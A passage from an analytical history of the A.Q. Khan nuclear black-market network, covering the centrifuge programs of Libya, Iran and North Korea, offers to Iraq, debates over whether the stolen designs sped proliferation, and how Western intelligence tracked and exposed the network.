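Albright and Hinderstein were more impressed by what Libya had bought. They thought in 2006 that Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade if the network had not been exposed. That would have required working rotors, several more tonnes of gas and a trained staff, none of which Libya had in 2003. The date seems too early, but the program ended before the network had finished delivering, and nobody can be sure the program would have failed. The United States and Britain dismantled it in 2004 under IAEA oversight, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

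### Iran

Iran bought less and did much more with it. It turned to the black market in the mid-1980s because, by its own account, it had failed to finish its power reactor at Bushehr or to obtain fuel technology openly from other countries. The IAEA said it could not reach a conclusion about this explanation, according to a summary in the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's newsletter *核不拡散ニュース No.0076*.

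In 1987 the network gave the Iranians a handwritten page that offered first a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, then plans and calculations for a complete plant, and then materials for 2,000 centrifuges (IAEA, 2006). Iran showed inspectors a copy in January 2005, with no dates, names or signatures, and said that no other document about the offer's contents survived.

According to the IAEA (2005) report, Iran told inspectors that the network had delivered only some components of one or two disassembled centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. The IISS dossier adds that Khan gave the Iranians information about suppliers so that they could buy other items themselves. Khan had taken roughly the same things from the Netherlands, along with his own experience.

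The network also gave Iran a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it, which is work for a bomb rather than a reactor. According to IAEA reports as late as November 2007, Iran maintained that it had not asked for the document. That is possible, since the network later gave Libya weapon drawings as an extra, but Iran had an obvious reason to say so even if it was false. Inspectors found no evidence that Iran had bought the equipment for the process.

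It is also unclear who in Iran was buying. According to Iran, the head of its atomic energy organization made the decision, the prime minister endorsed it and the military was not involved. The IAEA found this consistent with its own information. But the IISS dossier identifies one of the main Iranian negotiators in 1987 as the representative of a military front company.

For six years the purchase led to very little. Iran told the IAEA that only three researchers worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993, trying to understand the machine and to make its parts in Iran. Three people could hardly have built an enrichment plant, so either the government did not yet care much about the project or Iran was understating its size.

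There may also have been more trade in those years than Iran admits. An IAEA statement of June 2005 mentions technical discussions between Iran and the middlemen between 1987 and 1993, when Iran said it had no contact with them. Laufer reports that Pakistan's government said P-1 parts were shipped to Iran between 1989 and 1991. General Beg was army chief for most of that time, so if the Pakistani dates are right, the timing of the sales no longer rules out his involvement. But the dates are undocumented, and they come from a government that wanted to present the affair as having ended long ago.

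In the next known deal, in 1993, Tahir offered an Iranian company designs and parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, enough to fill part of a plant, along with drawings of the P-2. President Rafsanjani sent officials to Dubai to settle the terms, and deliveries began in early 1994 on Iranian merchant ships.

Sources disagree about what Iran paid. The IISS dossier gives $3 million for the 1987 purchase and another $3 million as a first payment in 1993. Laufer, citing what Tahir told the Malaysian police, mentions $3 million only for parts delivered in 1994 or 1995. Iran may have paid the same amount twice. But $3 million seems a lot for drawings and pieces of one or two machines, and some accounts may well have attached a single payment to both deals. Either way, Iran paid a small fraction of what Libya did.

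Iran complained about the goods, which were old machines from Pakistan's own program. Some broke when the Iranians unpacked them and tried to assemble them. Iranian scientists later blamed their slow progress on the network's poor components. They were probably right in part, but they also traced some of their losses to a habit of their own technicians. A more experienced team would have known sooner which failures came from the parts.

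Iran kept asking the network for help despite the complaints. It admitted meeting the middlemen 13 times between 1994 and 1999. Tahir told the IAEA in 2006 that he had also sent Iran three complete P-2s in 1997 as models to copy. Iran denied receiving them, and Tahir offered no documents to support his claim. Iran also said it had done no work on the P-2 before 2002. Inspectors doubted this, and it would be odd for Iran to have paid for drawings of a better machine and then left them unused for six or seven years.

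The drawings were more useful to Iran than the old machines. They let it skip many steps in research and manufacturing, and its engineers decided to make centrifuges in large numbers themselves. One of the papers Iran showed inspectors laid out a plant of six cascades with 168 machines each. Iran later built a pilot plant at Natanz for six cascades of 164. The similarity is strong physical evidence that the network's documents shaped what Iran built.

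When inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges, in February 2003, they recognized a Dutch design with distinctive changes. Iran was then building a much larger underground plant next to the pilot plant, with room for about 54,000 machines. The IISS dossier estimated in 2007 that Iran had parts for only a few thousand and would still need to buy special steel abroad.

Iran was slow to get its centrifuges working together. At the start of 2007, about 370 were running intermittently in the pilot plant. By April, Iran had assembled roughly 1,300 underground in eight cascades, according to an IAEA letter cited by RFE/RL. American intelligence agencies judged in a late 2007 estimate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that Iran had made significant progress installing centrifuges but still had significant technical problems operating them.

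Khan had described Iran as a struggling customer, but in 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20 percent. Most of the separation work comes at the lower levels, so reaching 20 percent takes a program most of the way to weapon-grade material. Common Dreams (2012) attributes this step to the failure of talks in 2009, when the United States offered fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran on terms that Iran disliked. Iran's envoy to the IAEA said the new capacity showed that Iran did not need fuel from other countries.

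Khan's help also had a lasting drawback for Iran. According to Montgomery, Iranian engineers recognized that the P-1 was a poor design but did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. By then they had built a plant and a supply chain around the P-1 and had years of experience with it.

Libya's failure to build a working enrichment plant should be judged against Iran's slow progress. Iran received its first large delivery in 1994, and 13 years later it was still struggling to run its cascades continuously. Libya's program ended only about six years after its first assembled machines arrived. Iran had no working enrichment plant at that stage either, around 2000, but it already had a group of engineers making parts, while Libya was waiting for shipments.

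### North Korea

North Korea seems to have received the fewest machines, although nobody outside Pakistan and North Korea knows for sure. In 2005 Pervez Musharraf spoke of "probably a dozen" centrifuges. In his memoir a year later he wrote of nearly two dozen and mentioned P-2s among them for the first time. He did not explain the change. He was trying to blame Khan both times, which doesn't obviously favour either number. The IISS dossier says Western governments put the number at about 20.

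Even two dozen centrifuges could not make enough material for a bomb in any reasonable time. North Korea needed them as models to copy, so the number matters less than it might seem. Khan also supplied drawings and technical data and, reportedly, a list of what to buy and where, as he had for Iran.

The coaching may have helped North Korea more than the machines did. According to Musharraf, it included visits to top-secret centrifuge plants in Pakistan. Libyan technicians took lathe courses in Spain, and Iranians may have had some training in Pakistan, but North Koreans apparently saw working cascades and could question the people who ran them. Short of sending the Pakistani engineers abroad, this is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge. Only a government whose missile experts already had a reason to be at KRL could get this access.

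North Korea could make good use of such help. It had built its own reactor, separated plutonium from the fuel and developed missiles good enough for Pakistan to want them. These projects differ from making centrifuges, but they show that the state could organize difficult engineering over many years, regardless of how the enrichment program turned out.

By 2000 North Korea was looking for equipment and materials in industrial quantities. In April 2003 authorities stopped a French cargo ship in the Suez Canal carrying 22 tonnes of strong aluminium tubes from a German company. The paperwork listed a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer. The tubes matched the outer casings of URENCO centrifuges and were apparently the first part of an order for 200 tonnes, enough for 3,500 to 4,000 centrifuges.

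This is good evidence of North Korea's plans but weaker evidence that it could carry them out. Casings are among the easier centrifuge parts to make, as the Malaysian factory's experience suggests, and a program that has bought thousands of them may still be unable to make a rotor. In 2006 some American officials said North Korea might be close to finishing a plant with thousands of centrifuges, while other governments and independent experts doubted it. North Korea denied having a centrifuge program.

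In 2009, North Korea stopped denying that it had a uranium enrichment program. In November 2010, officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, to a building at the Yongbyon nuclear site, where he saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows and a modern control room. They told him that there were 2,000 centrifuges, already producing low-enriched uranium for a reactor. He had no way to check whether they were running.

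The hosts also said that construction had begun in April 2009. It is very unlikely that anyone could build a plant of that size from nothing in 19 months, so North Korea had probably practised somewhere else first. Montgomery thinks that North Korea was making the parts at home by about 2009, and that it chose better than Iran or Libya by basing its program on the P-2. Libya had also chosen the P-2, but the better design didn't help because Libya couldn't make it.

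North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not supply the material for its first bomb. Uranium enriched later has added to an existing arsenal. But the centrifuges may have helped restart the plutonium program, which North Korea had frozen under a 1994 agreement with the United States. The agreement collapsed after Washington confronted North Korea over enrichment in 2002, and North Korea resumed making plutonium. The two governments had other disputes, so the agreement might have failed anyway.

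### Iraq and others who did not buy

Khan also had potential customers who bought nothing. Iraq is the best-documented case, because inspectors found the papers in 1995 on a farm owned by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. An intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, described an offer made on Khan's behalf. The intermediary offered the bomb design and help with enrichment, and promised that Khan would bring in whatever Iraq needed from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. Because Khan could not easily meet the Iraqis during the international crisis, the memo suggested using a go-between in Greece.

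In a reply that inspectors also found, officials in Iraq's nuclear weapons program warned that the offer might be a sting by a foreign intelligence service. The worry was reasonable, because Iraq was under embargo and close to war, and an unknown man had offered exactly what the program wanted while Iraq's enemies were very keen to find out what it had.

Laufer writes that Iraq is believed to have turned the offer down. But the program advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample, which sounds more like caution than refusal. Former leaders of the program later told inspectors that no sample came. War began about three months after the memo, so Iraq may have run out of time.

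It is hard to say how much Khan could have added to Iraq's program. Iraq already had German engineers and European suppliers for its centrifuges, and it was putting more effort into another way of enriching uranium. But among the countries he approached, Iraq was probably one of the most able to use a bomb design.

Egypt and Syria reportedly also declined offers, according to Albright and Hinderstein, although investigators had not confirmed this by 2006. If the reports are right, at least as many governments refused Khan as bought from him. The reasons for the refusals are mostly unknown, though some governments may have thought, as Libya did in 1984, that they could not manage the technology. An insider who wants to spread what he knows still has to find someone who wants it, can use it and trusts him.

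### Enrichment in Iran and North Korea since 2010

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear program for a time, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Israeli strikes killed Iranian nuclear scientists, and on 22 June American forces struck Natanz, Isfahan and a second underground enrichment plant, at Fordow. The attacks severely damaged the plants. Iran then restricted inspections, and by the end of 2025 the IAEA could no longer say where the 60 percent material was. Further attacks followed in 2026.

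Shortly after the June strikes, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months because it still had the knowledge and the industry. The attacks of 2026 may since have changed that, but his reasoning shows how far Iran had come from the three researchers of 1987. Bombing Libya's boxes in 2003 would have ended its program, whereas Iran could in principle make new machines if enough of its engineers and workshops survived.

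North Korea has expanded its enrichment without being attacked. In September 2024 its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a hall of centrifuges. In June 2025 Grossi said the IAEA was watching a new building at Yongbyon that resembled another suspected enrichment plant, at Kangson. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, so outside estimates of how much uranium it enriches depend on satellite images and what the government chooses to show.

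## Whether the stolen designs saved the recipients time

Premise (D) is that Khan's customers, starting with Pakistan, got centrifuges sooner than they would have on their own. The best available test is to compare Pakistan with countries that built centrifuges without stolen plans. By that comparison, Khan's drawings did little to speed up Pakistan's first working centrifuge and may have delayed it. It is harder to say whether the drawings had saved time by the mid-1980s, when Pakistan had enough uranium for a weapon.

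### Kemp's comparison

For his 2014 article, Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and used formerly secret American and British government studies. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the article, he counted 21 programs and said the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

He found that most countries had managed without much help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 of them had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that 13 of 20 did so without outside help and that several of the others could have done the same. Both counts come to about two thirds.

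The teams could be very small. Australia's program began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Libya paid Khan's network at least five times as much and never enriched any uranium.

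Kemp's explanation is that the basic centrifuge has changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved greatly almost everywhere. He thinks the hard part now is running a research program, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this because of their own institutions.

He estimated that Pakistan took six years to complete the centrifuge design it eventually used. Montgomery cites this estimate and compares it with Kemp's average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. If both numbers are right, Pakistan took three times as long with stolen plans as those countries took without them.

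### Why a stolen design could be slower

A spinning cylinder bends and shakes at certain speeds but runs smoothly above and below them. A short cylinder can enrich uranium without reaching the first of these speeds, so it is called subcritical. A longer cylinder separates more, but it must pass through at least one of these speeds as it accelerates, and the vibration can destroy it. The design Khan brought home was of this longer, supercritical kind, with several sections joined together.

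URENCO had abandoned the design before Khan took it, according to Montgomery, who again follows Kemp. The drawings also didn't explain why the designers had chosen a particular material or dimension, so Pakistani engineers who wanted to simplify a part could not tell whether its design was essential or just convenient for a Dutch factory.

PAEC had been planning a subcritical machine with a single cylinder. When Pakistan switched to Khan's plan, it also had to change the rest of its enrichment plans, which caused further delay. So the drawings may have slowed Pakistan down partly because they looked so valuable. A government that had just obtained URENCO's secrets was unlikely to tell its engineers to build something cruder.

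Kemp's explanation depends on what kind of machine the P-1 was, which was still in dispute in 2004. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, experts close to URENCO described it as a simple machine without joined sections. That would rule out Kemp's explanation, but sources who spoke to a trade newsletter within a week of the inspectors' first visit to Iran's plant at Natanz said the machines there were supercritical and probably had several sections. A Dutch investigation had also concluded that Pakistan copied a Dutch design called CNOR, which makes a Dutch origin for the P-1 more likely. Western officials told Hibbs, who is quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2006), that Pakistan abandoned this design around 1985 for the German G-2. That fits Kemp's view that Pakistan had started from a poor design, although the design had been in use for years by then.

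### How the dates change the answer

Kemp's two figures measure how long it took to complete a design. Other milestones give different answers, and so do other starting dates.

PAEC's project began in February 1975, when Bhutto approved its centrifuge laboratory, ten months before Khan came home. If PAEC had kept to a simple machine and taken the average two years, it would have finished around February 1977. Pakistan first enriched uranium 14 months after that, in April 1978. If we count the two years from Khan's return, Pakistan was only four months behind the average, and if we count from the founding of his laboratory in July 1976, it was three months ahead. These gaps are approximate, because a country may finish a design some time before or after it first enriches uranium.

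The same dates also show how slow PAEC could have been on its own and still kept up with what happened.

| Milestone | When Pakistan reached it | Time since Khan's return | Time PAEC had to match it, from February 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First enriched uranium | April 1978 | About 28 months | 38 months |
| Settled production design | About the end of 1981 | Six years, by Kemp's estimate | Nearly seven years |
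| Enough uranium for a weapon | Mid-1980s | About a decade | A little over a decade |

The date for the production design is based on the assumption that Kemp's six years started with Khan's return. It roughly fits Khan's later claim, reported by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982. Khan had good reason to claim an early date, so his claim is only weak support for the estimate.

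If PAEC had been about 60 percent slower than the average country, the drawings would have helped it produce its first enriched uranium sooner. That is easy to imagine for a new project in a country with little industry. But the drawings would have helped it reach a settled design sooner only if it had been more than three times as slow as the average, which is much harder to believe.

Kemp's average is of little use for judging the third milestone, because most of that decade was spent scaling up, and Khan's supplier list probably helped with that more than his drawings did. Comparing designs therefore leaves out what may have been his most useful contribution.

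### Whether simple machines are a fair comparison

A subcritical centrifuge is easier to build but does less separating, which engineers measure in separative work units per year. Nuclear Engineering International puts simple machines at about one unit or less, and the designs Khan saw at an estimated two to five. Before 1992 Pakistan had a capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 units a year. That would have taken 9,000 to 15,000 simple machines at one unit each, or 1,800 to 3,000 of the better ones at five units each.

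Pakistan could have built many simple centrifuges or fewer advanced ones, and it isn't clear which would have been quicker. Kemp's small plant would have been enough for a first bomb, but a government that wanted an arsenal to counter India's had more reason to want the better machine, even if it took longer to develop. Kemp thinks export controls still help to limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges, and the theft gave Pakistan a way around those controls.

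Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry than Pakistan in 1975, so an average that includes them probably makes PAEC look faster than it would have been. But neither country went on to build a bomb, and both may have treated centrifuges as a minor research project, whereas Pakistan's government wanted results urgently. Without knowing the staff and budget of each program, it is hard to say which difference matters more.

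Kemp's argument about progress has a similar problem with dates. He told MIT News that the technological barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, which is when Pakistan was building its plant. Pakistan may not have been able to do in 1975 what most developing countries could do in 2014, because good machine tools and electronics were harder to get.

The interviews are valuable but may be biased. A technical director has an interest in saying that his team worked everything out for itself, and Pakistani directors had an extra reason to say so if they disliked Khan's fame. Kemp also used government studies and the technical requirements of the machine, so this possible bias doesn't make his conclusion wrong.

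According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that export controls make the job harder, because countries have to develop the technology at home and spend time finding out why things go wrong. Good foreign help should therefore save time. So Kemp's case against Khan's drawings is mostly that they were the wrong kind of help, because they gave an incomplete plan for a difficult machine.

### Montgomery's argument that the transfers slowed proliferation

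Montgomery had reached a similar view of Khan's customers in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), nine years before Kemp's article. He found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been "unable to significantly cut development times" and said they lacked tacit knowledge. He was arguing against people who thought only aggressive export controls or regime change could stop a determined government. If the customers were less advanced than they seemed, there was time to bargain with them.

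He also thought the difficulty of passing on practical skill helped explain the network's shape. A passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, describes a hub with spokes, with each customer depending on the central supplier rather than on other customers. Iran's repeated meetings with Khan's middlemen are consistent with this, since a customer who could learn everything from the drawings would have had less reason to keep coming back.

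By 2025 Montgomery had gone further and argued that the spread of Khan's centrifuges had, on balance, slowed proliferation. Like Kemp, he argues that the plans led Pakistan, Iran and Libya to attempt a complicated machine they were badly placed to build. He adds that the customers were all buying the same parts, so once foreign intelligence services knew what one program needed, they knew what to look for in the others.

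North Korea's order for aluminium tubes was a clue of this kind. North Korea later gave the United States samples of its tubes, which had traces of highly enriched uranium on them. Libya's centrifuges went to the United States in early 2004, so American engineers could examine machines of the same type as Iran's. Montgomery says knowledge of these systems helped sabotage Iran's program, including through Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked the plant at Natanz.

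The argument about shared parts is plausible, but it is about exposure and doesn't show that the designs slowed anyone's engineers. It supports a net loss only if a home-built program would have stayed hidden longer. That is doubtful for Iran, because an Iranian opposition group exposed the Natanz site in 2002 and may well have exposed a plant full of simpler machines too.

"Slowed" is also an odd word for Libya's program, which had been making no progress on its own. Exposure ended the program, but it is hard to argue that Libya would have had a bomb sooner without Khan. Montgomery also wrote the 2005 article before Iran and North Korea had large plants. Their later success doesn't disprove his claim about development times, since both still took many years, but it makes Khan's help look more useful than it did then.

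### The argument that the transfers saved time

Montgomery presents his essay as a reply to the usual view that the network sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, for which he cites Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). He also cites Kroenig's count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, where "sensitive" covers uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and weapon designs.

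It is reasonable to think the stolen designs saved time. A country that receives a design doesn't have to choose between several methods or test versions that turn out to be useless. It can start ordering materials at once, and different teams can work on different parts because they know how the parts should fit together. Even if the design is flawed, correcting it may be quicker than starting from scratch.

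Comparing how often recipients and other countries got the bomb doesn't easily show whether the designs saved time. A government that seeks secret help is usually trying harder than one that doesn't, so its success may come from the effort rather than the help. But many recipients were weak, which would make the help look less useful than it was. Fourteen transfers are too few to separate these effects with much confidence.

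Albright and Hinderstein make the most direct case for Khan's importance. In 2005 they judged it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. A year later they wrote that even drawings and a few components had let Iran "skip many difficult research steps". They also thought Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges or nuclear weapons without extensive foreign help.

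They are probably right about Pakistan, but this is weaker evidence of Khan's importance than it seems. Foreign assistance includes the parts, materials and machine tools that PAEC was already buying before he came home. Pakistan could have badly needed European suppliers and still managed without his drawings. The time he saved would then depend on how quickly PAEC's own buyers could have found the companies on his list.

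Skipping research steps does not always save time, because a team that copies a design may have to do the research later, when its plant is already half built. Albright and Hinderstein don't give a figure for the time Iran saved or compare Iran with countries that had developed centrifuges alone.

There is better evidence that moving people can save time. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by perhaps five to ten years after the Second World War. The estimate is rough and covers other technology as well as centrifuges. But the Germans, including Zippe, spent years in Soviet laboratories, where they could see a machine fail and try something else the next day. Khan did the same for Pakistan to some extent, though he had less experience with whole machines. His foreign customers mostly got documents,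 old equipment and meetings.

### Pakistan

The drawings probably saved Pakistan little or no time on its first working centrifuge, and may have delayed it by about a year. But Khan also brought suppliers, and he ran a laboratory that could spend freely. By the mid-1980s, the designs, suppliers and money together had probably given Pakistan enough uranium for a weapon somewhat earlier than PAEC would have managed alone, perhaps by a few years. That estimate is partly a guess, because PAEC never got the chance to finish its own centrifuge.

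PAEC's test records from 1975 and 1976 would be the most useful evidence, and could settle what Alam had achieved by April 1976. Kemp's argument would be much stronger if they showed a simple machine close to separating uranium. If they showed little beyond plans and orders, Khan's return would look more like the rescue he claimed it was. Kahuta's records could show how long the engineers spent on problems that a simpler machine would not have had.

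### Iran

Iran told the IAEA that it began its enrichment program in 1985 and obtained the blueprints in about 1987. Nuclear Engineering International describes a first phase, lasting until 1997, in which Iran tried to get a centrifuge to work. Judging by these dates, the drawings look almost useless, since that phase ended about ten years after Iran obtained them, and Kemp's average for a simple machine is two years.

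The small size of Iran's early team, three researchers, only partly explains its slow progress, since Australia also started with a tiny team. Counting from the large delivery of 1994, Iran took about three years, close to the average. The delivery had little direct military value. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that its 500 machines could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, so Iran gained mainly by copying them.

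The stolen designs probably saved Iran some design work, and they let it start planning for large numbers of machines without first inventing one. But Iran could probably have succeeded without the network, since it had engineers and money, and many other countries had built centrifuges alone. A simpler machine of its own might have given it a working cascade just as early. Iran would then have had a weaker machine to copy, though it might also have moved on from that design sooner.

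We can't tell whether the designs saved Iran time without knowing what the Iranians had done between 1985 and 1987, before the blueprints arrived. If they had a promising design of their own, that would suggest Khan's plans diverted them from it. Staff lists for each year would help separate the effect of the drawings from the effect of a small budget. Kemp's interviews in Iran may contain some of this information.

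### Libya

Libya saved no time in practice, and it is harder to say how much it would have saved if the network had survived. Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya could have assembled its plant in about four or five years, with enough capacity for roughly ten weapons a year. By its own account, Libya had made no progress before it turned to Khan, so even a plant delivered ten years late would have been a large gain.

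This makes Libya the best example of why average development times can mislead. A country that can build a simple centrifuge in two years gains little from a bad set of drawings, but one that can't build a centrifuge at all may gain a great deal from a seller who promises to do everything, provided the seller delivers.

Libya had ordered a workshop that might have made the missing rotors, and the network had supplied manufacturing information for almost all the centrifuge parts. Inspectors found the workshop's equipment still in its boxes in January 2004, so nobody can know what Libyan technicians would have done with it. The closest available test would be to compare the Libyan technicians' training records and the rotor instructions with what Iran's technicians needed before they could make rotors reliably.

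### North Korea

North Korea, which had the P-2 design and coaching in Pakistan, is the customer most likely to have saved time on enrichment, though not on its first bomb. Khan's main deliveries seem to have begun in the late 1990s, about 12 years before Hecker visited the finished hall in 2010. That is far longer than Kemp's two years for a single design, but it includes building a plant said to contain 2,000 machines. Pakistan took about a decade after Khan's return to produce enough uranium for a weapon.

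The main uncertainty is when North Korea started its enrichment program. Nuclear Engineering International says it may have begun in the late 1990s or sometime in the 1980s. If it began in the 1980s, Khan's help looks valuable, because North Korea's engineers had already worked for ten years or more without any known success. If it began with Khan's help, there is no earlier effort to compare it with, and a country able to build reactors and missiles might have developed a simple centrifuge just as fast alone.

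The uranium traces on the tubes aren't enough to show whether the stolen designs saved North Korea time. The traces might have come from North Korea's own enrichment or from contaminated Pakistani equipment. Contamination is plausible because inspectors found highly enriched uranium on the centrifuges Libya had bought. To settle the question, inspectors would need purchase records from before Khan's deliveries and access to the site where North Korea ran its first test machines.

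## How the network was watched and finally exposed

Premise (E) is that other governments do not find out about a covert program in time to stop it. Stopping one takes three steps, which can happen years apart: somebody has to learn of the program, people with authority have to believe it matters, and a government has to act. The Dutch suspected Khan by October 1975, but Pakistan did not put him under house arrest until early 2004. For most of that time, Western governments knew a lot about his purchases but very little about his sales.

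### What governments knew by 1979

A centrifuge plant is very hard to find from the air, but the United States knew about the plant at Kahuta within three years of the founding of Khan's laboratory. According to Laufer, the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after American intelligence learned of the plant. Pakistan's purchases probably revealed more than the building did, because they involved so many foreign companies.

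The aid cut-off didn't last. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Laufer writes that Pakistan's new importance ruled out meaningful sanctions, and that this became settled policy after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980.

From 1985, US law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The BBC journalist Gordon Corera (2006), in a talk on his book *Shopping for Bombs*, said the administration kept certifying this even though it was "pretty obvious" that Pakistan had the bomb. Many people who were in Congress at the time feel that officials lied to them. The certifications may have been defensible on a narrow reading of the law, since a country can own every part of a bomb without having assembled one. But President George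 H. W. Bush stopped issuing them in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, which suggests that the war had influenced the decision to certify at least as much as the evidence had.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) describes this as one of several failed attempts to reconcile nonproliferation with other American aims in Pakistan. So the United States knew about the plant in the 1980s but put other aims first.

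Corera thinks closing down Khan's purchasing network in those years might have prevented the later sales. He is probably right, because many of the same people were involved in both the purchasing and the sales. But sanctions on Pakistan would not have been enough, because the suppliers were mostly in Europe. European governments would have had to stop them, under export laws that did not cover most of the parts.

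### How the exports went unnoticed

Khan began selling in the mid-1980s. Laufer says Western intelligence services apparently missed the change completely because they believed he was still working only for Pakistan. Their knowledge of his work for Pakistan may have made the change harder to see. They could attribute any suspicious order connected with Khan to Pakistan's program, and a sale to Iran could pass through the same companies as a purchase for Kahuta.

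Corera puts much of the blame on European governments. They knew who the suppliers were and monitored their phones and order books, and one supplier told Corera he knew every deal he did with Khan was watched. European businessmen also seem to have driven the 1987 sale to Iran, from which Khan received less than a quarter of the proceeds, so someone listening to their calls had some chance of hearing about it. But the deal took place in a Dubai hotel room and consisted mainly of documents, so it may have left little trace in order books.

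There were other hints. From 1987, Khan's laboratory published papers containing technical information that American and European governments would normally have kept secret. In the late 1980s German intelligence investigated possible Pakistani help to Iraq, and perhaps to Iran and North Korea. By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected Pakistan of helping Iran's centrifuge program, but Albright and Hinderstein say little was done. In 1995 inspectors found the Iraqi memo about Khan's offer. Pakistan's government even published an advertisement, which Laufer dates to 1999, listing gas centrifuges among the equipment for export.

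These hints look more convincing now than they did then. The papers could have been published out of scientific vanity, and the memo might not have been genuine. Corera also thinks that Western officials generally underestimated what developing countries could do with the technology. American analysts viewed Libya before 1999 as an "inept bungler", according to *Case Study: Libya*, a chapter in the 2005 report of the US commission on weapons intelligence. The analysts were mostly right about Libya's abilities, but analysts watch a country and its suppliers less closely when they don't take the country seriously.

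### Inside the network by 2000

In the late 1990s the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, began to focus on the businessmen around Khan. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation of the 2003 war, states that intelligence had shown by early 2000 that Khan was discussing sales and was at the centre of an international network.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, followed the network from then on. In April 2000 it reported that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one customer in the Middle East, thought to be Libya. By September it reported that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In March 2002 it concluded that Khan had moved his base out of Pakistan, was running the business through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. By July 2002 it considered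 the network central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program.

American intelligence had similar information. The US commission says that by 2000 there was information about centrifuge shipments to Libya. The agencies later learned, through what George Tenet called "operational daring", that the network had also supplied a bomb design. The details are still classified, so outsiders cannot judge how early the agencies knew or how complete their knowledge was.

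An official British review of weapons intelligence, published in 2004, credited the success to a team of experts who worked on the network for years and to close cooperation with the Americans. British agencies also agreed early to share all their information at working level, however sensitive. The review acknowledged that luck had helped. It also acknowledged that it had chosen cases it could discuss because intelligence had helped expose them, which made successes more likely to appear. British and American agencies also badly needed a success after their failure over Iraq's weapons. The US commission was more cautious and thought the American agencies were not well placed to repeat what they had done in Libya.

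The agencies knew much more about what Libya had bought than about its ability to use it. In 1999 American analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later, after the new information arrived, they moved the date to 2007. According to a 2004 estimate, the 2007 date had been unrealistic because it ignored the difficulties the Libyans were having.

The commission says analysts made the same basic error they had made with Iraq, treating the purchase of parts as the ability to make them work. They did so partly because spies had collected far more information about purchases than about anything else, and partly because many technical analysts did not understand what industry and science a country needs to build a weapon. Some CIA analysts held simulation workshops in 2001 and 2002 to test their views on Libya, but they had little time and little support from their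 managers.

### The Tinners and the CIA

The CIA had some kind of source in Malaysia. *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, OODA Loop's summary of a press report based on American officials' accounts, says the agency had penetrated the SCOPE factory, where Urs Tinner supervised the production of centrifuge parts. It doesn't say that Tinner was the source, but he later claimed to have helped end Libya's program. Hirter's entry in the Swiss political yearbook also records 2008 allegations that members of the Tinner family had worked with the CIA.

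Urs Tinner, at least, was probably an informant. The public record does not establish when he started, what he passed on or how much his father and brother did. The starting date matters because if the CIA recruited him before he joined the factory in April 2002, its own informant was setting up the machines that made parts for Libya. If he came forward in 2003, he may have been trying to protect himself as the network came under pressure.

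Swiss court files might have answered these questions, but the Swiss government destroyed most of the evidence. GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, describes how this happened. In July 2006 the justice ministry learned that the material seized from the Tinners included plans for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, used its emergency powers to order the destruction of everything the police had seized from them, saying the plans might otherwise fall into the wrong hands.

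GPDel found the order disproportionate. The council had waited 16 months before it seriously considered the risk, and by then there was no specific threat. It could have improved the security of the plans instead. Nobody had separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time, so ordinary evidence was destroyed along with them. The council never discussed a US suggestion to give the plans to a state legally entitled to hold nuclear weapons, which would have let Swiss prosecutors go on consulting them.

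Hirter also reports the allegation that the CIA asked for the destruction to protect its informants. The American offer is some evidence against this, since an agency that only wanted to suppress the case would probably not have offered prosecutors access. But the offer covered the weapon plans, and informants' names were more likely to be in other papers. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Die CIA, Pakistans Atombombe* (2019) describes the Federal Council as under massive American pressure from 2006 to 2013. The United States probably wanted to secure the plans and also protect its sources, and destroying everything did both.

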